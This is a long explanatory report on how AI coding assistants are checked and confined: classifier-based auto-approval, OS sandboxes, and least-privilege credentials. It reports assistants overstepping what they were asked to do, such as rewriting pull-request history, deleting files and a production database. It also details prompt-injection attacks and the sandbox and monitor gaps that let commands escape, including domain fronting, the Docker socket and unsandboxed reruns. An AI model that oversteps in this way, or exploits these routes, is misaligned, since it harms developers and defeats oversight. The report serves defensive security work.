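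Sometimes the assistant doesn't apply the developer's rules as written. In earlier versions of Gemini CLI, the mode that skips approval prompts ignored the details of these rules, so a rule that allowed only a command for printing text would in effect allow every command. Google fixed this in the same April release that changed trust on build servers.

### Auto-approval by a model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. The assistant may read files and edit most files in the project without review. The classifier decides whether to block shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also ignores very broad rules that developers have written, because these would let commands skip the classifier.

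The classifier receives what the developer typed and the tool calls the assistant made. The assistant's explanations are left out so that it can't argue for its own action, and the results of tool calls are left out to keep planted text away from the classifier. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and blocks uncertain cases. If it blocks something, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

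Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions, using a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

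The second stage removes most of the needless blocks, but it also lets dangerous actions through more often. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the developer had agreed to. For example, a developer may ask the assistant to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change), and the assistant may overwrite the change's history on the server, which the developer never mentioned. The classifier can treat the request as permission for this. A vendor makes the same kind of mistake when it reads too much into "trust this folder".

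Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully checked each action. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In August 2026 the company nevertheless made it the default for new sessions on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

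The argument for the new default compares auto mode with a typical user instead of a careful one. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had stopped. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because developers chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

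When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code instructs the assistant to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer. VS Code's similar feature, Assisted permissions, prompts the developer whenever its model doesn't approve a tool call. Microsoft says this "is not a security boundary", because the model can make mistakes.

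Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode, which OpenAI has since updated. However, the average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves and the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

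Also in July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that text hidden in an open-source library could lead Claude Code and Codex, in their auto-approval modes, to run an attacker's program when a developer asked for a security check. The institute doesn't think going back to human approval would solve this, because tired or hurried people can't intervene meaningfully. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI instead blamed set-ups that combine untrusted text, a shell and sensitive data in one process, with only a classifier for protection.

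### Approving a command without knowing its effects

Developers and classifiers usually judge a command by its text, which may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what the command deletes. The developer would see the same approval prompt whether the command removes only the old build files or also removes the source code and its history.

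Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which careless work could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when nothing checked the assistant's commands. In a second test of 102 tasks, the developer asked the assistant to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. The rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without checks. The researchers used other companies' models for both the assistant and the classifier, and the runs without checks used a different harness. The results are therefore better evidence of the weakness of judging commands by their text than of how often Anthropic's own product fails.

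Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a container with no network access and records what it changes. A model then compares the changes with the developer's request. If the changes go beyond the request, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the assistant the reason. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the test with destructive tools, and from 14.8% to 10.0% in the other test.

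They also made a harmless version of each destructive tool, to see whether Caper would block safe work. In their own harness, Caper blocked 1.0% of these. When the same model had to predict the effects by reading the files, it blocked 61.8%, because it couldn't rule out harm.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so commands that need to reach a real outside service don't fit this design well. A tool could also run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later. Neither test included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to deceive it.

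## How does isolating the workspace work, and where does it stop?

A developer or classifier that approves a command has to predict what it will do. A sandbox doesn't depend on that prediction, because the operating system checks each file and network connection when the running command tries to open it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, makes the same case. It explains that an assistant can inspect a command before starting it but can't control the programs that the command then starts.

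### One test run inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux laptop and again asks the assistant to fix the failing test in the cloned library. This time a stranger has hidden a few lines of code in the test suite that try to add a command to the developer's shell startup file, read an SSH key and send it to an outside server. The model requests "npm test", the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests.

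Before starting a sandboxed command, Claude Code turns its settings into a list of permitted paths and network domains. According to Anthropic, the command can by default write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added, and can read nearly everything on the computer. In the sandbox's automatic mode, Claude Code starts the command without an approval prompt.

The test runner starts several other programs, and the same limits apply to all of them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how Git, package managers and test runners inherit limits in the same way in Codex. Without this inheritance, the limits would be useless here, since npm itself does little except start the programs that the project specifies.

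When the hidden lines try to change the startup file, the kernel blocks the change and returns an error such as "Read-only file system". (The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it handles every program's requests for files and connections.) The hidden lines can still read the SSH key, because the default rules limit writing much more than reading. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name the files that commands may not read.

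The key still has to leave the laptop, and a sandboxed command has no direct connection to the network. Claude Code runs a proxy, a program that relays traffic, outside the sandbox and sets the command's environment so that most programs send their requests through it. The proxy checks the requested server's name against a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt about any server not on the list. In auto mode, the assistant has to state in advance which servers a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. If access is denied, the proxy returns an error. A program that tries to bypass the proxy cannot connect.

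Claude Code includes the blocked server's name in the command's result, so the model can take it into account. The model may then submit the command again to run outside the sandbox, and in Manual mode the developer sees a prompt that describes the command as unsandboxed.

The hidden lines could also print the key, and the assistant's own program would then send it to the model with the rest of the command's output. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because that program sends the output from outside the sandbox. The key would leave the laptop, although the stranger wouldn't receive it this way.

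Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. If a command can use the network freely, it can send out any key it can read. If it can write anywhere, it can change a file that an unrestricted program will later run, and get network access that way.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Vendors mostly use sandboxing tools already built into operating systems. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) describes how Codex translates one general policy, such as "read only" or "write in the workspace", into different rules on macOS, Linux and Windows.

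On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. Codex starts each command through an Apple program called sandbox-exec and gives it a profile, a list of rules that matches the chosen policy. The rules apply to the command and everything it starts. Claude Code's rules also block Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another, and most network connections other than the one to its proxy.

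Linux has no single equivalent, so vendors combine several mechanisms.

- Bubblewrap is a program that starts a command inside namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of some part of the system. In its own view of the file system, the command can find the developer's home directory marked as read-only. In its own network namespace, it has no connection to the outside.
- Landlock is a kernel feature with which a process can restrict its own access to files, without administrator rights. It doesn't change what the process sees, only which operations on files the kernel will carry out. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* dates it to version 5.13 of the Linux kernel.
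- Seccomp filters system calls, the individual requests that a program makes to the kernel. A filter can refuse every attempt to open a network connection, for example. It is less useful for deciding between two files, since the same system call opens both.

These mechanisms overlap, and vendors have changed how they combine them. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap with seccomp as the default, and OpenOxide describes the Landlock code as a backup. Claude Code requires bubblewrap, but its seccomp filter is optional. The filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

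Codex also sets a flag that stops a sandboxed process from gaining higher privileges by starting a program that normally runs with an administrator's rights. According to OpenOxide, the process can't remove this flag.

### Containers, virtual machines and remote machines

A sandbox around individual commands leaves the developer's tools and files in place. The alternatives move some or all of the work elsewhere and differ mainly in what they still share with the host.

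A container is a group of processes with its own file system, built from a prepared image instead of the developer's disk. A dev container holds a project's development tools, so everyone on a team works in the same environment. Both normally share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A micro virtual machine is a stripped-down version that starts quickly enough to use for a single task.

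| Set-up | Kernel | Access to the host's files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Host's | The host's own files, within the rules | Off, filtered or open, by setting |
| Container or dev container | Host's | Folders mounted from the host | Depends on its configuration |
| Virtual or micro virtual machine | Its own | Folders that someone shares with it | Depends on its configuration |
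| Remote machine | Another computer's | Only what someone sends | The remote machine's network |

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process inside a container take over the host. NVIDIA's team points out that coding assistants routinely run arbitrary code, so an attacker who controls that code can try to exploit such flaws directly. The team recommends a virtual machine and expects its overhead to be modest compared with that of running the model. It considers gVisor, which handles a program's system calls outside the host's kernel, better than sharing the kernel completely but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

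For most projects, the folders a developer mounts probably matter more than the kernel. If someone mounts their home directory into a dev container so that Git and the cloud tools work, the container holds the same SSH keys as the laptop. Microsoft says a dev container's access to the host depends on its mounts, permissions and network settings. OpenAI's example container for Codex has a firewall that permits only listed destinations, but OpenAI warns that if Codex runs there without its own sandbox, a malicious project can still send out anything inside the container, including the developer's Codex login. OpenAI says to use this setup only with trusted repositories, which rules out the cloned library.

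A remote machine often has to download packages before it can run the project. Codex's cloud service can use the network to install them during a setup phase, and the assistant then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. OpenAI removes the configured secrets after setup. GitHub offers Copilot users short-lived Linux machines for the same purpose.

Limits that developers set on a laptop may not apply in a cloud session. Microsoft warns that local approval and sandbox settings don't configure its cloud sessions, and that closing the editor doesn't shut down the remote machine. Old code and credentials also build up on a virtual or remote machine that nobody clears. NVIDIA's team suggests using a new machine for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

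### Why a Git worktree protects nothing

Several products can run each session in its own Git worktree, a separate folder that holds another branch of the same project. Two assistants can then edit the same source file without overwriting each other, and the developer can discard one set of changes. This is convenient, but some product menus call it "isolation", which makes it sound like a security measure.

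A worktree is an ordinary folder, not a security boundary. A process that starts there has all the rights of the developer's account, so it can open the developer's SSH key, use the network, or walk up the directory tree and edit the original copy. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* also distinguishes keeping files separate from restricting a session.

A worktree can complicate a sandbox. Its history is stored in the main project's .git folder, so Claude Code has to let sandboxed commands write there, outside the worktree, to record commits. It still blocks changes to the hooks and configuration in that folder, because Git could later run programs named in them.

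### What the products do by default

The table shows default settings. For the two products whose sandbox is off by default, the last three columns describe the sandbox once the developer turns it on.

| Product and date | Sandbox | Writable paths | Network | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Off | Workspace, a temporary folder, folders the developer adds | No domains until someone approves them | Shell commands and the processes they start |
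| Codex on the developer's machine, June 2026 | On | Workspace and temporary folders, except .git, .codex and .agents | Off | Shell commands, the processes they start, and built-in file operations |
| VS Code with Copilot, November 2026 | Off | Configured paths | Open | Shell commands, the processes they start, and the session's MCP and language servers |

Codex may begin in a read-only mode until the developer trusts the folder. Copilot's command-line version leaves its sandbox off until the developer enables it. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says that the sandbox then stays on for later sessions and covers most commands and tools. It covered only shell commands when GitHub (2026) announced it in June. Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, the last two from Google, also have sandboxes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*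 describes these as giving the assistant freedom in the project folder while protecting the rest of the host.

Whether these settings take effect can depend on the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on native Windows, and Copilot's requires a recent version of Windows 11. Codex has its own Windows sandbox.

VS Code's sandbox allows network access by default, which is the weakest default in the table. The sandbox protects sensitive locations such as SSH keys, but a command could still send out the project's source code, or a password in a file that the rules don't cover. Microsoft tells developers to restrict the network separately. It probably allows network access by default because so many builds download packages, and developers would soon turn off a sandbox that broke their builds.

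### Rules that allow by default and rules that deny by default

If the workspace uses a list of forbidden files, the assistant can read any secret that someone forgot to list, usually without anyone noticing. A list of permitted files blocks access to anything left off it, so forgetting a file that the build needs makes the build fail, and the developer finds out within minutes.

Claude Code uses both kinds. It blocks writing and network access except where a rule permits them, but it allows reading except where a rule forbids it. If the developer installs a new cloud tool that keeps its login in a new folder, sandboxed commands can read that login until somebody adds a rule forbidding it. Anthropic has a stricter setting that removes access to the home directory and other places with users' files, but developers have to turn it on.

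OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system for Codex, still in beta, that comes closer to denying every kind of access by default. A developer writes a profile that can grant read access to the few system files that common tools need, write access to the workspace, and network access to named domains. If the profile has no file rules, file access stays restricted, and if it lists no allowed domains, all network requests fail. More specific rules override broader ones, so a developer can block the Documents folder but allow access to one project inside it.

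The assistant has to work inside the workspace, so OpenAI's example still needs a list of forbidden files there. The list blocks files whose names end in ".env", which commonly hold passwords. The assistant could still read a password in a file called settings.txt.

When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest. NVIDIA's team recommends a similar arrangement for both files and the network. The assistant can read and write in the workspace, apart from configuration files, and use a few listed exceptions elsewhere. Everything else needs approval each time, and a company-wide list blocks access to some files even if the developer approves it.

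### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls three controls mandatory, based on its experience of attacking such systems. It doesn't publish success rates, so this is expert judgement rather than a measured result. Its reasons hold up well when checked against the attacks in earlier cases.

The team advises blocking network connections except to known destinations. An attacker who can misuse a command wants either to send data out or to open a remote shell, a connection through which they can type further commands. The block makes both much harder. The team also advises limiting which servers can look up internet names, because an attacker can hide data in the lookups.

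**Blocking writes outside the workspace** protects files in the home directory that affect programs unrelated to the current project. The shell runs its startup file whenever the developer opens a terminal. Git's personal settings can redirect traffic to another server. An attacker could also put a fake copy of Python in a folder that the shell searches for programs, and the developer would run it the next time they typed "python".

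**The assistant should not be able to write to its own configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can define MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the assistant runs automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. If the files are part of the project, a harmful change can also reach everyone who clones it. The team goes further than most vendors and wants to bar the assistant from making these edits even with the developer's approval, so that only the developer can make them, by hand.

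That last requirement is inconvenient for anyone who likes to have the assistant set up its own tools. But it removes the prompt that a tired developer might accept, and people rarely change these files, so editing them by hand takes little effort.

Codex comes closest to meeting all three controls by default, although it doesn't protect the .vscode folder, where VS Code keeps its build tasks. Claude Code's sandbox meets them for shell commands once it is on, but Claude Code's editing tool works outside the sandbox, under permission rules instead. VS Code's sandbox doesn't meet the first control until the developer restricts network access.

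The team recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't require it. That makes sense if the network block works, because a stolen key then wouldn't reach the attacker. Since network filters have gaps, a developer with valuable keys should probably treat the recommendation as a requirement.

### Tools that the sandbox leaves out

In Claude Code, the sandbox applies only to shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, while MCP servers, hooks and several helper programs run with the developer's full access. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading the SSH key therefore doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. A developer who wants to protect the key has to restrict access in both the sandbox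 settings and the permission rules.

VS Code's sandbox covers MCP servers and language servers, the background programs that give an editor information about code. Microsoft still relies on the permission system to control the built-in reading and editing tools.

Anthropic lets users cover everything by running the whole Claude Code program inside its separately available sandbox runtime or in a container. The same rules then apply to the built-in tools, the hooks and the MCP servers. NVIDIA's team recommends this approach for entire editors. Isolating the whole program takes more work to set up, because the rules have to allow for everything that the assistant itself and the project's commands need.

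### Permitted domains can carry data out

Most development work needs access to at least a package registry and a code-hosting site. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the server's name and, by default, doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. If the developer allows github.com so that the assistant can download a dependency, the proxy can't distinguish that download from an upload to a stranger's project on the same site. Anthropic cites github.com as an example of this danger.

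The program inside the sandbox supplies the server name, so the name can be false. In a technique called domain fronting, a program names a permitted server when it opens the connection, then asks for a different server inside the encrypted traffic. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt the traffic and check the contents, but Claude Code's domain list then no longer applies to traffic through that proxy, so the company has to do all the filtering.

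Attackers can also exploit the lookup that turns a domain name into an address. A permitted name might resolve to an address on the developer's machine, or to a special address where cloud machines get their credentials. Claude Code's proxy now refuses names that resolve only to such addresses, but before version 2.1.284 it connected to whatever address the lookup returned. Codex makes a similar check when a developer turns on its network filter. OpenAI says this check reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a hostile server could change the address between the check and the connection.

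Turning the network off avoids all of this. It is practical when a library's dependencies are already installed, as they often are when the task is to fix one test.

### Commands that run without the sandbox after all

If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A developer who had turned the sandbox on could lose its protection by copying the settings to a new laptop that lacks the program. Another setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex displays a warning at startup when bubblewrap is missing or can't work properly.

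The model can ask to rerun a refused command outside the sandbox, which is another gap. In auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow this, and if the developer has turned off permission checks, nobody does. A rule the developer wrote earlier can also approve it. For example, a rule allowing every command that starts with "curl", a common program for transferring data, also allows curl to run outside the sandbox. With permission checks off, Claude Code also lets sandboxed commands reach domains that aren't on the allowed list, unless the developer has made the list strict. Developers who skip the prompts because they have a sandbox may therefore be less protected than they think.

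A project can also loosen the sandbox. Claude Code has a list of commands that always run outside it, and the project's own settings can add to that list unless an administrator or a launch option has made the sandbox compulsory. These commands still go through the usual permission checks, but the cloned library's authors could at least propose which commands run outside the sandbox, and a developer who trusted the folder may never have looked at the settings file.

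Anthropic's strict mode turns off the second run, and Microsoft likewise counts unsandboxed fallback among the things that weaken VS Code's isolation.

### Local services with wider rights

A sandbox limits a process and whatever that process starts, but not a program that was already running and accepts requests from the sandboxed process.

A sandbox can fail to protect the host if it allows access to Docker, the most common program for running containers. The docker command sends requests through a Unix socket to a background service, which runs the containers and usually has administrator rights. A sandboxed process that can use this socket can request a container with the host's whole disk mounted inside, then read or change any file on it. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the socket effectively gives access to the host.

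Docker commands fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need them have to let them run outside it. This is dangerous because docker compose reads its instructions from a file in the workspace. The assistant can write that file from inside the sandbox, and Docker will then carry out the instructions outside it.

Windows users have a related problem when they run Claude Code in WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. WSL2 uses a Unix socket to start Windows programs on the host. Only the optional seccomp filter blocks this socket, so without it a sandboxed Linux command can start a Windows program that runs outside the sandbox.

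### Files that the host runs later

Even a sandbox with no gaps lets the assistant write to the workspace, because developers use it to edit files there. The developer then opens the same folder in an editor, commits the changes and runs the program, all outside the sandbox.

According to The Next Web, Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that planted text could get past the sandbox in four popular coding tools by making the assistant write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on.

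Anthropic tries to close this route by blocking sandboxed commands from writing to certain files in the workspace. The list includes Claude Code's own settings, the list of MCP servers, shell startup files, the folders where VS Code and JetBrains editors keep project settings, and Git's hooks and configuration. It also covers files that would make Git treat the workspace as if it were the inside of a repository and apply the settings there. On Linux the sandbox deletes some of these if they appear while a command is running. Ordinary rules can't exempt a file on the list, so the only way to allow writes to it is to turn off the file restrictions altogether.

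This is a list of forbidden files, so it can miss some, as Microsoft's first fix for Copilot did. Some files that Anthropic knows about can't go on the list because the assistant has to edit them to fix the library. These include build scripts, tests and source code, which all run when the developer uses them.

Developers can review the assistant's changes before running anything outside the container, but they need to check for new files as well as edits to the source. Running the project's tests and builds in the same container as the assistant is safer, because it doesn't depend on the developer spotting a harmful line. The developer's editor then has to work in the container too, or its extensions will read the files on the host.

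### What isolation saves and what it breaks

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts can reduce approval fatigue, but the figure is the vendor's own and does not measure how many attacks or accidents the sandbox stopped.

Anthropic said in the same 2025 announcement that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated", but its current guide says that sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary". Microsoft also describes VS Code's sandbox as an added layer that can't replace a virtual machine or a separate user account.

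The costs are mostly broken tools. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists a good number:

- Jest, a popular program for running JavaScript tests, can hang until the developer turns off its file-watching helper.
- On a Mac, command-line tools for GitHub, Google Cloud and Terraform may fail to verify encrypted connections, and Git can't use SSH.
- Most database programs can't connect to an outside server, even a permitted one, because they ignore the proxy.
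- Switching branches in Git can fail if it would replace a protected file.
- On recent versions of Ubuntu, a security policy stops bubblewrap from working until an administrator changes it.

Each remedy tends to weaken the sandbox. Suppose the library's tests need a database running on the laptop. On a Mac, the developer can let sandboxed commands connect to local services, but the setting opens every port on the machine, including those of services that have no password. On Linux the setting has no effect, and Anthropic advises running the command that needs the database outside the sandbox. Here that command is the test suite, which runs more of the stranger's code than any other part of the project. Starting the database inside the sandbox, or putting the database and the tests in one container, avoids the problem but takes more setup.

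Practitioners recommend isolation less often than some other precautions. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied Reddit discussions about AI editors from January 2023 to March 2026. They found 446 posts reporting a security or privacy problem, and 1,318 comments on those posts that gave practical advice. Of these comments, 105 (8%) advised running code in a sandbox, while 345 advised changing the editor's settings, 239 checking the code by hand and 232 using version control. The researchers' broader category of "isolation" has 199 mentions, but 94 of them concern running a model on one's own computer, which keeps code away from the vendor but doesn't restrict the assistant's commands.

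The comments show what people on Reddit advise, which may differ from what they do, and many date from before the main products had a sandbox. The advice also suits the problems people were reporting. Of the 297 posts about security, 28.3% described an assistant deleting files or folders, while 2.7% concerned prompt injection. A sandbox stops a command from deleting files outside the workspace, such as the developer's photographs, but it doesn't stop the assistant from deleting the project, because the workspace has to stay writable. To guard against that, the developer needs a copy that the assistant can't change, such as one on a server where it has no write access.

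## How can an assistant be given only the access its task needs?

A copy of the project on a server survives an assistant's mistake because the assistant doesn't have permission to change it. Developers can apply the same reasoning to every file, key and service that an assistant could use. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. A sandbox can enforce these limits once someone has decided what the job requires.

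Running an assistant under a developer's account violates the principle of least privilege for almost any single task, because the account accumulates the rights for everything its owner does over months or years. An assistant correcting a spelling mistake in a README needs to write to one file, but under the developer's account it may also be able to log in to a production server.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes what can reach the assistant from what an affected process can reach afterwards. Least privilege restricts what the process can reach, so it limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks.

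### Accounts, variables and tokens

One old method is to create a second user account on the laptop and run the assistant under it. The operating system then blocks the assistant from reading the developer's SSH keys and other private files, provided their permissions exclude other users. The same restriction applies to MCP servers and hooks that the assistant starts, which some sandboxes don't cover. A separate account doesn't restrict network access, and the assistant can still connect to a local database that has no password.

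Sharing files between the two accounts is awkward. Git's ownership check gives an error if the assistant's account works in a folder that the developer owns. The assistant can have its own clone instead, but the same check then blocks the developer from using Git there. This protects the developer, because Git could otherwise use the developer's rights to run programs named in the assistant's clone. The developer and the assistant then have to exchange changes through a server.

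A second account doesn't protect secrets that the developer passes to it. The assistant inherits the shell's environment variables, so the developer should start it with only a short list of harmless ones. A test that prints its environment then can't reveal a cloud key. Some tests will fail until the developer adds variables they need, such as a database address or a licence key, preferably with values that work only for testing. Filtering the variables achieves little if the assistant can read the file from which the shell loaded the key. GitHub's *Securing developer workspace* advises keeping secrets out of both environment variables and unencrypted files.

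Some tasks need a credential. For Codespaces, its hosted development machines, GitHub recommends tokens that can write only to the repositories the developer will edit and read any others the work requires. It also prefers short-lived tokens to stored ones. In Stepankin's test, planted text caused the assistant to send out a GitHub token from a local file. A thief could have done much less with that token if it had covered one repository for an hour. But a token limited to one repository blocks changes that span a library and a service in separate repositories, unless someone issues a wider token, and a long session stops when its token expires.

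Even if a token is limited to one repository, the server can't use it to check whether the developer wanted a particular change there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. Secrets can also reach more people than intended. GitHub warns that anyone allowed to create a codespace for a repository can use the secrets stored for that repository's codespaces.

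A proxy can keep a key away from the assistant. The assistant's command sends a request without the key to the proxy, a small program outside the sandbox, which checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. Planted text then can't make the assistant upload the key. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of arrangement a protected subsystem, whose contents other programs can use only through designated entry points.

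The assistant can still misuse the service through the proxy, so the proxy should check the requested operation as well as the destination. A proxy that adds the developer's key to every request is another confused deputy. Some software needs extra work to use the proxy, such as tools that must sign each request with the key themselves and database programs that ignore proxies.

### Read-only tools, protected branches and central settings

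A read-only database account would have prevented the deletion at Replit. It would also have blocked legitimate changes, such as adding a column for a new feature. The limit has to apply to the credential itself, because an assistant with a read-only database tool can still open a shell and delete the records if it finds a password with full access in a settings file.

Read-only access also doesn't stop data from leaving. A tool that only fetches web pages can put a secret in the address it requests.

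A protected branch is a line of development that the code-hosting site lets people change only under certain conditions. Teams usually protect the branch from which they release software and require another person's approval for changes. This keeps an assistant, or a thief with its token, from putting code directly into a release, but it also means someone must be available to review even an urgent fix. The arrangement follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one.

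Organisations can also require signed commits on protected branches. A signature proves that someone used a particular key, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the commit if the assistant can use the key freely. GitHub advises requiring a fingerprint or similar check for each use, which stops a script from signing unattended but would become tedious when an assistant commits every few minutes. Branch protection does not stop build servers from running proposed changes before anyone reviews them.

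All of these limits are weaker if the project can change them. For example, npm's ignore-scripts setting stops packages from running their own scripts during installation, which would have blocked the script in the altered versions of Nx. GitHub suggests putting the setting in both the project and the developer's home directory, but npm gives the project's configuration file priority, so a malicious project can turn the scripts back on. Some legitimate packages also need these scripts to finish installing.

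A central setting has to take priority over the project's settings and the developer's. Claude Code's managed settings do this, and GitLab lets administrators decide whether developers may approve a tool for a whole session. This prevents a project from granting itself rights, or a tired developer from granting them. Developers with unusual projects then have to wait for an administrator, and some may switch to a tool that nobody manages. A developer working alone can get part of the benefit by keeping the limits in a file that only an administrator account can edit, as long as the assistant can't use that account.

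### Three tasks, before and after

Suppose a laptop holds twelve secrets: two SSH keys (for a code-hosting site and a production server), two tokens (for the code-hosting site and for publishing packages), logins for three cloud accounts, a database password, and keys for four other services. They open eleven services, since one SSH key and one token are both for the code-hosting site. The developer's account can write to ten places that matter: eight project folders, the settings in the home directory, and a folder shared with colleagues.

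The counts below are illustrative, not measurements. They leave out temporary folders and the assistant's connection to its own model.

| Task | Access | Secrets | Writable locations | External services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Before: the developer's full account | 12 | 10 | 11, plus any public server |
| Documentation fix | After | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependency upgrade | After | 1 | 2 | 2 |
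| Deployment | After | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the documentation fix, the assistant edits one folder offline, and the developer reviews and uploads the result. Because the assistant is offline, it can't check whether links to other sites still work.

To upgrade a dependency, the assistant needs access to the project folder and the package manager's download folder. It downloads packages from the registry without a login and uses a short-lived token to propose a change on the code-hosting site. If a proxy added the token to the assistant's requests, the assistant would hold no secrets.

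For the deployment, the assistant only calls a deployment service to release a version that people have already reviewed. The service holds the production credentials, and the assistant's token can only start the release of one application. If the release fails, the assistant can't log in to the server to find out why, so the developer has to supply the error logs.

The deployment has less access than the upgrade by these counts, but a mistake in it reaches users immediately. Counting permissions helps find excess access, but it can't compare the harm that two permissions allow. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by weighting actions. Reading the user's own data without a task-related reason has a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money has a weight of 27.

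### Writing the limits for each task

Few developers would write new limits for every small task, so researchers have tried getting a model to write them. Sharma and colleagues tested several such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, team chat, travel and office work. For each of 97 tasks, they constructed tool calls that the task didn't need and measured the share that each defence would allow, weighted by harm. None of the tasks involved coding, so the results show how the defences behave but don't give rates for coding assistants.

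In one task, the user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust a scheduled rent payment. An attacker has added text to the notice asking the assistant to change a different scheduled payment so that it goes to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows the tool by name allows both. Across all the tasks, rules that listed only the names of the necessary tools left 35.5% of the weighted excess open. Rules that also fixed the exact arguments, which the researchers wrote using the known solutions, left 0.2% open. A rule that allows "git push" without specifying the server is like the rules that listed only tool names.

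The defence Progent has a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request and revise it as results come in. Progent left 10.3% open, and the assistant completed 87.6% of the tasks with or without it. Without the revisions, the open share rose to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls that Progent allowed hardly changed. Access can therefore shrink during a task without making the work much harder. Another defence, AC4A, wrote its rules only once, and the share of completed tasks fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules in all these runs.

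Claude Code's auto mode left 30.1% open, more than any other defence in the comparison, though it reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. It mainly blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's declared environment, so it may allow an unnecessary action that doesn't look dangerous. The result also depended on where the researchers put the calls. They used the system prompt because auto mode allowed every call placed in the user's message, which is consistent with a classifier that treats the developer's words as consent.

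In repeated runs, each of these defences gave the same answer on 91% to 98% of the calls, and the differences between most of them were too small to rank them reliably. Auto mode's figure was higher by more than this uncertainty. The researchers didn't report attack success rates, because AgentDojo's standard attack failed against their assistant even without a defence. In such a test, a defence can appear perfect because the model never proposed the harmful call.

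### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

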